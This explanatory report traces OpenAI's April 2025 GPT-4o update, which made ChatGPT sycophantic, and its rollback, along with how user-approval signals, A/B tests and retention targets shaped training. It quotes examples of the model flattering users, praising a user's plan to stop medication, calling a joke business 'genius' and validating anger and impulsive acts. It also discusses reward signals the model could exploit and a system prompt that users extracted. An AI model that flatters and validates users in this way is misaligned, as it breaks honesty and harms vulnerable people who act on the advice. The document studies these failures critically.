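# Engagement metrics in ChatGPT's personality updates and the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

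## How ChatGPT's personality is trained, tested and paid for

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI runs on a series of large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write answers. OpenAI launched one of these models, GPT-4o, in May 2024. In the spring of 2025 it was ChatGPT's default, the model that users got unless they picked another. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In late April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed much of what they told it, and withdrew the update within days. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o, then restored it for paying users after a protest, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

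Both episodes raise the question of how far users' approval, and OpenAI's interest in having users come back, shaped the way the model talked to them. Answering it requires some knowledge of how a chatbot gets its personality.

### How OpenAI makes an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, describes the process step by step. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. To make an update, staff often test many small adjustments to the training separately, then combine them in one model.

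Training starts with a pre-trained base model, which has learned from general text and can continue a passage but has no settled way of answering a person. All later training is called post-training, and it gives the answers their form and tone. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models until its own answers resemble them.

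The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and each response gets a score, called a reward signal. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once. It says they are based on whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful, whether it is safe and follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it.

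The relative weight of these signals matters as much as their content. OpenAI has published neither its weights nor its formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each r is an answer's score on one signal, and each w is the weight of that signal. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66 if liking carries a fifth of the total weight, but loses by 0.70 to 0.75 if liking carries half. The change in weight reverses the result even though the quality signal is the same and nobody has asked for flattery.

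OpenAI learns what users like mainly from two kinds of data, together called user-approval signals. Thumbs data are users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on single ChatGPT answers. Side-by-side preferences are users' choices between two answers to the same prompt. Users usually give this feedback before acting on an answer, so it is poor evidence of whether the advice turned out well.

Once a candidate model is trained, OpenAI's staff run offline evaluations, which test it on fixed sets of prompts before real users see it. These tests cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the results as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Before release, experienced model designers also spend a good deal of time talking with the candidate and judging how it feels to use, which OpenAI informally calls a vibe check. This check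 is meant to catch faults that the automated tests and user trials miss, and it depends partly on the designers' taste.

OpenAI can block a release based on its safety evaluations. In the spring of 2025, the tests that could block a release mostly checked whether a malicious user could do harm with the model's help. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It measured false statements and deception too, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. It had no sycophancy test that could block a release, a gap that the April update exposed.

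The last step is a small A/B test, in which OpenAI gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behavior with that of other users. OpenAI looks at thumbs data, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", which it does not define. Usage patterns could well include retention, the rate at which users come back to the product, for example daily or weekly. Retention differs from daily active users, the number of people who use the product on a given day. That number can rise through new sign-ups even while existing users leave.

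After release, OpenAI can still change ChatGPT's tone without retraining the model by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions it gives the model before every conversation. In April 2025, staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the update's sycophancy. On Monday they began replacing the model itself, which took around 24 hours. The system prompt, users' custom instructions and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations all affect its answers, so a screenshot of one gushing reply is weak evidence about training.

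### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Agreement and praise are not sycophantic in themselves, because agreement is often correct and praise is often deserved.

Before the April update, OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI first released the document in May 2024 and revised it in February and April 2025, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow such documents. The April 11, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a section titled "Don't be sycophantic". Under it, the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question. The model may show that it understands the user's opinion but should not adopt it merely to agree. The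 model should also criticize users' work when they ask it to.

One example in the Spec shows the limits of warmth. A user admits to cheating on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive it. The acceptable answer sympathizes with the guilt and fear the user may be feeling, explains that forgiveness is personal and that nobody can predict her response, and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. The unacceptable answer is "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry. Everyone makes mistakes." Both answers are kind, but the second makes a prediction that has no basis, and a user who believed it might handle the next conversation with the girlfriend badly. OpenAI lists the example under honesty, as a white lie that goes too far, and refers readers from there to the rule on sycophancy.

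The rule is a default that a user or developer can override with an explicit request, such as asking for nothing but encouragement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that such defaults should not change because of hints, which is roughly what happens when a model praises a user who seems to want it. The same post calls the Spec a target and concedes that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with it. The April rule is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI intended but no evidence of what the reward signals favored.

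Definitions of sycophancy vary. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates excessive praise from agreement and validation, since a model can dispute a claim while overpraising the person who made it. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, judged sycophancy in a 2026 study, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, by whether the model was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations it examined, but in 38 percent of those about spirituality. A model's overall sycophancy rate therefore depends a good deal on the mix of topics.

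Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, uses "sycophancy" to mean that a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. This definition includes a cause of the behavior, so testing whether the pursuit of approval made GPT-4o flatter its users requires a definition that describes only the behavior.

### Three points where user signals can enter

User signals can affect a chatbot at three points, and public argument about GPT-4o often runs them together.

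One way thumbs data can affect ChatGPT is through the reward used in training. If OpenAI turns the data into a reward signal, each round of reinforcement learning pushes the model toward the kind of answer that earns a thumbs-up. This changes the model itself, and the effect can spread to prompts that no user ever rated.

Staff can also use user signals to choose between finished versions of a model, even if training used no user data. For example, they might run an A/B test on two versions and release the one users prefer. Each choice is limited to the versions training has already produced, but consistently choosing the version users like could change the product a lot over many updates. Decisions to withdraw or restore a model are also choices of this kind.

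Finally, engagement can influence ChatGPT through a company target. If managers ask a team to raise retention, the team will look for changes that bring people back, and may settle on a friendlier tone, better memory or faster answers. The target can affect what staff choose to build even if retention isn't part of any reward signal or launch criterion.

Evidence for one of these points is not evidence for another. An admission that OpenAI trained on thumbs data does not show that it trained on retention, because a user can click thumbs-up and never return. Similarly, a memo that sets a goal for daily active users does not show which reward signals OpenAI used. The remedies also differ, because OpenAI could stop training on thumbs data and still choose whichever candidate model users liked best.

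OpenAI's public statements are often too vague to show how feedback and usage data affect its models. Announcing GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from the model's admirers "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The feedback could have led to new reward signals, a different choice among candidate models, or just a list of things for staff to work on. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether users get done what they came for, and that it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. This shows that OpenAI tracks retention, but not how it uses the data.

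The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI or to push upgrades. In its example, the model should tell a free-plan user who is short of money that the free plan may be enough. A model could follow that rule in every conversation and still have been released because users came back more often in an A/B test. OpenAI has since described the rule as a broader commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That commitment covers the company's own conduct, but OpenAI still judges which time on the site is beneficial.

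OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT and sells subscriptions. In September 2026, its release notes listed plans called Go, Plus and Pro, with Pro at $100 or $200 a month. The company introduced advertising on the Free and Go plans in February 2026, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026), so the decisions of April and August 2025 came before the advertisements.

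### Chronology

OpenAI explained little about the two spring updates when it released them. A post on its community forum, *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), describes the model after the March update as more intuitive and collaborative, with fewer emojis. Willison (2025) complained that the release notes amounted to a single tweet. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the new version had "improved both intelligence and personality" (post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*, 2025). The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's internal name for the April update was HH, and that the late-March version it went back to was called GG.

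- May 2024: OpenAI launches GPT-4o in ChatGPT.
- March 27, 2025: OpenAI releases the late-March update (GG).
- April 24–25, 2025: OpenAI rolls out the April update (HH).
- April 27, 2025: Staff change the system prompt to dampen HH's behavior.
- April 28, 2025: OpenAI begins the return to GG.
- August 7, 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT.
- August 2025: OpenAI restores GPT-4o for paying subscribers after they protest, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts.
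- January 29, 2026: OpenAI announces the final retirement and reports that 0.1 percent of users still choose GPT-4o each day.
- February 13, 2026: OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT but keeps it available to software developers.
- April 3, 2026: Business, Enterprise and Edu customers lose their remaining access, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Kinds of evidence

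Nobody outside OpenAI has published an inspection of the reward signals behind these models, so the available evidence is indirect. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had not disclosed the internal benchmarks it uses to decide on a release, had described its fixes only in outline, and had not arranged for independent verification of them.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
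|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published accounts | Which signals and tests the company admits to using | The weights, or motives the company left out |
| Employees' accounts and internal memos | Company targets and disagreements among staff | That a target changed the training of a particular model |
| Theory and training experiments | That rewarding approval can produce flattery, and under which conditions | That it did so in GPT-4o |
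| Studies of users | How people rate flattering answers and react to them | What OpenAI did with such ratings |
| The user protest | That some people valued GPT-4o highly | How typical they were, or whether flattery was the attraction |
| Tests of finished models | How sycophantic a version is on a given set of prompts | Why it is so |
| Lawsuits | What plaintiffs allege, and what any released documents contain | That an allegation is true, before a court has ruled |

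## OpenAI's published account of the April 2025 update

OpenAI explained the April update in two posts. In a short post on April 29, 2025, it attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer post on May 2, it described the training, testing and decision to launch, and acknowledged that some of its testers had sensed a problem beforehand. The posts are most credible where they include admissions that embarrass the company, and both omit facts that only OpenAI has.

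### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday, April 25. The Friday entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave users little idea of what had changed. It lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" meant to make the model more proactive, but does not mention a new reward signal.

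By April 26, when The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) first covered the release, Altman had admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering heavily) and promised a fix. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend. According to OpenAI, it was clear by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as expected. The same day, Altman wrote that the "last couple" of GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reported.

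Users had meanwhile posted many examples on social media. When one man told the model that he was going to stop taking his medication, its reply began "I am so proud of you" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy after app is accused of being*, 2025). Another user submitted a joke plan for selling excrement on a stick. The model called the plan "genius" and praised the user's thinking on production, safety and marketing (Willison, 2025). According to the user, it also recommended putting $30,000 into the business. A third user asked about having saved a toaster at the cost of three cows and two cats, and the model answered that this was not "wrong", just "revealing" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*).

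Some of these people were plainly testing how far the model would go, so their examples are poor evidence of how often ordinary users got such answers. But OpenAI itself wrote on May 2 that the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It linked this behavior to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. Three days earlier, it had said only that interactions with the model could be uncomfortable, unsettling or distressing.

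OpenAI first tried to repair the update by changing the system prompt late on Sunday night. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an "antidote". OpenAI did not publish either version, but the user @elder_plinius had extracted both from the chatbot, and Willison compared them. The old prompt contained the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new one replaced it with "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

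OpenAI confirmed that the "vibe" line had not caused the trouble, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. Willison, who had at first blamed the line, added both points in a later correction. The new wording was a stopgap while the company replaced the model. McLaughlin's explanation was therefore incomplete at best, since the main fault lay in the trained model, and a prompt can counteract trained behavior but not remove it.

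OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday, April 28, and spread it over about a day to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today", in a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The rollback had reached all users by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

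### What OpenAI says went wrong in training

OpenAI had prepared several candidate improvements for the April update, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes each may have helped tip the model into sycophancy once they were combined.

Testing changes separately can miss a problem that appears when they are combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user is wrong about something, and the existing rewards score a frank answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one. Three planned changes would each reduce that lead by 0.04. After any one of them, the frank answer would still score 0.06 higher, but after all three the flattering answer would score 0.02 higher, and training would start to push the model toward flattery. The real changes were not all changes to rewards, and their effects need not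 simply add up.

OpenAI describes one change in more detail than the others, an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI does not say what the primary signal measures.

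A new signal can weaken an old one in two ways: by taking a share of the total weight, or by scoring answers further apart than the old signal does. If the primary signal gives two answers nearly the same score, a thumbs signal that scores them far apart can determine which ranks higher overall, even with a small weight. OpenAI has not said which of these happened, or whether both did.

Nor has it said how it turned clicks into a reward. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model, a separate program that predicts how people will judge an answer. Textbook reward models learn from pairs of answers, of which a person has chosen one. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

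P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Thumbs data come as single answers with a click attached, so the simplest equivalent is

P(thumbs-up for A) = σ(r(A)).

When two answers to the same prompt are compared, any difference in score must come from the answers, but a thumbs-up may depend as much on the user's mood or the topic as on the quality of the answer. Lambert thinks the resulting reward probably made it too easy for the model to raise its score without giving better answers. He knows the methods and his reconstruction is plausible, but he had no access to OpenAI's system.

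OpenAI defends the thumbs signal as often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong." That is a reasonable argument for using thumbs-down ratings, but the company makes no similar claim about the thumbs-up, and Lambert wondered who regularly clicks it.

OpenAI also hasn't made clear how new its use of thumbs data was. Willison (2025) was surprised that the April update seemed to be the first to use the data this way, since OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years. Yet OpenAI's first post described teaching its models with thumbs data as if it were normal practice. These accounts could both be true if earlier versions used the data indirectly, for instance to select good example answers, and the April update was the first to use it as a separate reward.

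OpenAI had already chosen models by what users liked before the April 2025 update. According to its release notes, it shipped a GPT-4o update in August 2024 that its experiments and feedback showed users "tend to prefer", though it admitted that it could not tell them exactly how the answers differed.

OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, gave memory a much larger role in posts reported by The Decoder. He wrote that when memory was new, the plan was to let users see the profile the system had made of them. According to him, people took offense at lines such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the profiles were hidden, and the "extreme sycophancy" training followed. He offered no documents, and OpenAI doesn't mention this in either post. His account suggests that users' displeasure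 could also shape a model through staff decisions to avoid offending them.

### Why the review did not stop the launch

The update passed nearly every quantitative check. Offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behavior, and the A/B test seemed to show that the small group of users who tried the model liked it. However, some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

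OpenAI says staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but had not made it an explicit part of hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says testers "had been told" to focus on tone and style, which goes further than OpenAI's wording. The company was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects the user back, but had not made either part of the release process.

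Managers then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experienced people disliked it. They launched it. OpenAI says they did so because of positive signals from users who had tried it, and calls the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then tested it partly by counting them. If training had made the model flatter users for approval, that same flaw would raise its score in the test. The testers' unease was stronger evidence than its vagueness suggested, because it didn't come from those ratings.

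Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the vibe check. Lambert was more forgiving. He estimated that a release like this involves hundreds of signals, and said researchers learn to distrust a gut feeling when the measurements look good. That is a reasonable explanation for the decision, but OpenAI wasn't measuring sycophancy, even though its own rules said the model should avoid it.

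Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, was glad that the company had plainly admitted it had not tested for sycophancy, and hoped it would now test for every goal in the Model Spec. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, he also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown and whether the rollback had really solved the problem. The New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) wrote in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. They also found that OpenAI had begun developing its own test before the April launch and concluded afterwards that it had to work faster.

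Ryan Lowe, another former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the longer post but objected to any training on thumbs-up data, which he considered risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, wanted no training signal to come from users. OpenAI could meet that demand and still learn from the ratings, for example by having staff read conversations that users rated thumbs-down, but it has not promised to exclude all user signals from training.

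### What the explanation leaves open

OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and hedged most of it, saying that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely" amplifying the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported, with less hedging, that teams at OpenAI examined what went into the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The firmer wording may reflect what the company learned after May 2, or it may be the same finding without the qualifications.

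OpenAI has not published a comparison showing how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, memory, and fresher data each contributed to the sycophancy. Measuring this would require retraining the model without each change in turn, keeping everything else the same, and comparing its sycophancy with that of the original update. OpenAI's posts also omit the weights, the offline evaluation scores, and the A/B test figures, so outsiders can't tell whether users liked the update slightly more than the old model or much more.

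OpenAI tracks "usage patterns" in A/B tests, but its May 2 post omits whether users who tried the update used ChatGPT more or came back more often. It reports that they liked the update. This omission matters most for the question of commercial pressure. Employees later told The New York Times that these users did come back more often. The post establishes that user approval influenced both the training and the launch, but not what part retention played.

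Lambert argued at the time that the update resulted from a simple training and evaluation mistake, not a pursuit of engagement. Many respected people around him believed that OpenAI had made the change on purpose and reversed it only because of the backlash, but he thought they were mistaking error for malice. His evidence was that people who train model behavior at the leading laboratories had told him that retention "isn't remotely on their radar". This is useful testimony about the trainers, but much weaker evidence about the people who choose between finished models. Lambert himself describes the A/B tests as measuring "engagement time", a more specific phrase than any OpenAI used.

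### Which version came back

OpenAI wrote only that it had returned to "an earlier version" with more balanced behavior. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as the one from late March, while *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a November 2024 model, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, without giving a source.

OpenAI almost certainly went back to the late-March version. In its April 29 release notes, it says that it "reverted the most recent update to GPT-4o", and the previous update was the March 27 release. Going back to November would have meant also undoing the January and March updates. The reporters also say that OpenAI chose the March version because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

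The November date may come from how OpenAI labels models for developers. In March, OpenAI offered them the new version only under a label that always points to the latest model, and planned to release a dated version in the following weeks. Someone looking for the newest dated model before April could easily have chosen November's, though this is a guess.

People had complained about the March version too. In late March one user wrote that ChatGPT had gone from "neutrally and cold" to talking like a youth pastor trying to seem cool, according to CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour*. eWeek traced the flattery to the March 27 update, and Altman's remark about the "last couple" of updates also covers it. OpenAI had thus removed the worst version and restored one that Altman had also called too sycophantic.

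OpenAI's explanation is incomplete. OpenAI says it introduced the new thumbs reward in the April update, so that reward cannot explain flattery in a model released four weeks earlier, unless thumbs data had already influenced training in some other way. Something else must have contributed in March, and OpenAI does not identify it in either post.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

Across the two posts, OpenAI promised changes to training, testing, communication and users' control over the model's tone. Readers can use its release notes to check, in part, whether it made these changes.

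| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch | Hard to verify, since a blocked launch need not become public. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, within a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test for interested users in some cases | The release notes do not mention one. |
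| Explain known limitations with each incremental update | Done for a voice update in June 2025. Missing from several later notes about tone, including those of February and March 2026. |
| Let users choose among several default personalities | Done. By January 2026 users could select a base style and adjust warmth and the use of emoji. |
| Seek broader, "democratic" input on default behavior | Done at least once. The September 2025 revision of the Model Spec drew on a public consultation. |

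OpenAI also promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process. It has evidently built some, since it reported that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* repeated the company's figure. It is not publicly known whether a bad score has ever stopped a release. Fortune (2025) quoted Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford University, as saying that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models, and that targeted fixes might bring only small improvements.

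Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, explained the thinking behind the personalities in a Reddit question-and-answer session, which TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with* covered. Her team was looking for a default that all users might find palatable, which she called "not feasible" but still worth working toward. It was also preparing preset personalities, because people would find these easier to understand than "30 sliders on traits". Preset personalities address complaints about tone but do less about excessive agreement, since a model with a dry manner can still endorse a bad plan.

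OpenAI's vaguest promise was the one most directly related to engagement. In its first post, OpenAI said that it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not define this or say how it would measure it, and it did not repeat the phrase in its May 2 post. A company could ask people weeks later whether the advice they got had helped them. It could also count how many of them came back, which is far easier, but then it would be correcting its overreliance on thumbs data by relying more on retention. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs data as a reward.

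On October 29, 2026, eighteen months after the rollback, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, to give shorter answers with less "excessively flattering language", according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes*. It also published a technical annex on the update's drawbacks, which disclosed much more than users learned in April 2025. The new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, as Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 after adjustment for length, and its score on a mental-health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68. But OpenAI's release note included no example conversations or before-and-after results for flattery, so outsiders could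 not tell whether the update had reduced it.

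## What employees and internal memos say about usage targets

Some OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times whether people who tried the April update came back to ChatGPT more often, which OpenAI did not say in its posts. For their investigation, published in November 2025, the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, while others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

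In December, The Wall Street Journal followed with *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), which draws on a memo by Altman and on unnamed people who had worked on GPT-4o. Both newspapers quote internal documents only in fragments, so readers depend on the reporters' judgment of what mattered in them. The two accounts agree where they overlap, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the same employees may have talked to both papers.

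### Return visits and the choice of HH

OpenAI began as a research organization, and at first its staff paid little attention to how often people used its products. Nick Turley joined in 2022 after working at Dropbox and Instacart, and became head of ChatGPT in 2025. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries on the record that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. Colleagues who were used to judging a system by how impressive it was asked him why it mattered "if people use the thing or not". OpenAI later bought the measurement company.

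By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Turley was then overseeing the update that became HH. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, and staff chose the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on users. Four employees said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

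In this account, retention matters late in the process, when staff choose between finished models that have passed other tests. None of the four employees is reported as saying that engineers rewarded the model for bringing people back. But if the models scored similarly on intelligence and safety, users' behavior could easily have determined which one OpenAI released.

Nobody has published the size of HH's advantage. On a service as large as ChatGPT, even a small one would be easy to detect. Suppose that an A/B test has 100,000 users in each group, and that 40 percent of those with the old model return the next day, against 41 percent of those with the new one. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

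√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100,000 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0022

or 0.22 percentage points. A gap of one point is more than four times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Across 500 million users, one point would mean five million more people returning the next day. The invented test would give managers good reason to believe that the new model brings people back, but it could not tell them whether those people came for better advice or for the praise.

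The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check and objected to HH. OpenAI had reported only that some testers found the model slightly off, but employees said HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The team had therefore identified the problem before the launch, even though OpenAI had no formal test for it.

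Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes." They do not identify who made the decision or quote anyone present on how much the return rate mattered. HH had also won side-by-side preference tests, and managers might have released it for that reason alone. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI knew HH raised daily returns when it launched it, but is weaker on whether that was the reason for the launch.

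Some people at OpenAI were concerned about chatbots that keep people coming back before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at the company, examined how Replika, an app that offers artificial companions, used OpenAI's technology. Some employees thought this use was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. Krueger told the reporters that some harm from training chatbots to engage people "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She was describing the general risk, and her remark does not show that anyone foresaw what HH would do.

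### LUPO, LM Arena and the dashboards

According to the Journal, users' preferences had been shaping GPT-4o's training since before its May 2024 launch. People involved in the training said OpenAI turned users' choices between side-by-side responses, which ChatGPT asks for millions of times a day, into a training signal. Staff called the approach LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

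One person who worked on the model said that OpenAI trained a separate language model to make the same choices as users. Engineers could then put that separate model into the training algorithm and "max out the score". This closely matches the textbook description of a reward model. Such a reward does not include retention, because a choice between two answers shows only which one the user liked at that moment.

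Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily this way improved little on its internal science and reasoning tests. They did much better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors put the same question to two models and pick the answer they prefer. OpenAI had placed an anonymous version there before the launch. When the company released GPT-4o, the model topped the site's leaderboard with record scores.

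LM Arena was a poor independent check on LUPO because its visitors make the same kind of judgment that the model was trained to satisfy. OpenAI's internal "win rate" was also a poor check because it came from similar comparisons. If users prefer one of two equally accurate models in 60 percent of comparisons, the cause could be clearer writing, more detail, a warmer manner or flattery, and the win rate doesn't distinguish between them. The flat results in science and reasoning suggest that users were responding to something other than greater ability in those subjects, but they don't show that it was flattery, since users could have preferred clearer explanations, which are a real improvement.

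OpenAI also tracked GPT-4o's contribution to daily active users on internal dashboards, and employees heard about the figures in company meetings and on Slack. The Journal reports that relying on user signals raised daily use considerably. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump" rather than a "small, statistically significant bump". The article gives no figure and describes no experiment that isolated the effect of LUPO. GPT-4o was also faster than the model it replaced and available for free, so part of any increase may have been unrelated to its personality.

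Engineers kept relying on user signals in later updates because of this success. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, though the Journal does not say when or which managers heard them.

LUPO complicates OpenAI's explanation of the April update, which singled out a new reward based on thumbs data. If OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on side-by-side preferences for a year, user approval was already part of its training when the company added that reward. This could help explain why GG, the March version, was also sycophantic, but it cannot by itself explain why the flattery got so much worse in the spring of 2025. OpenAI may have given LUPO more weight by then, or other changes may have weakened the signals that limited its effect.

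### Code orange and code red

OpenAI's executives use color codes to tell staff what to work on first. In the spring of 2025 they declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and put more people on the problem, according to the Journal. In October they declared another to speed up ChatGPT's growth. By then, Google's Gemini app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT at the top of the app store, and many users disliked GPT-5, the less flattering model that had replaced GPT-4o.

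Turley announced the October code orange to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that he said the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that listed goals, including a 5 percent increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

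There are two ways to reach such a goal, as a simple formula shows:

D = N × d / 7

ChatGPT's average number of daily users equals its weekly users multiplied by the average number of days each uses it that week, divided by seven. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. If they used it on an average of 3.5 days a week, an invented figure, there would be 400 million daily users, and the goal would require 20 million more. OpenAI could reach it by attracting 40 million more weekly users who used ChatGPT equally often, or by raising the average for existing users to about 3.7 days.

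The goal is therefore partly about retention, but it does not include instructions on how the chatbot should talk. Faster answers or a launch in a new market could help meet it. Turley's remark that the model was not connecting with users suggests he considered its personality part of the problem. No employee told the reporters that the memo included a request for more flattery.

Altman declared a "code red" at the start of December, two weeks after Google released a strong new model, Gemini 3. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed from its own sources that he had called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. According to the summary of the memo in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, he wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and better personalized, and to answer a wider range of questions.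 He delayed other projects, including advertising, to make room for this work.

A week later the Journal reported that Altman had also written in the memo that the company's first priority was to improve its models through "better use of user signals". He gave as an example reaching the top of LM Arena, where Gemini 3 had just beaten OpenAI. After Turley's October goal for visits, Altman was now setting one for user approval, which engineers could pursue directly in training.

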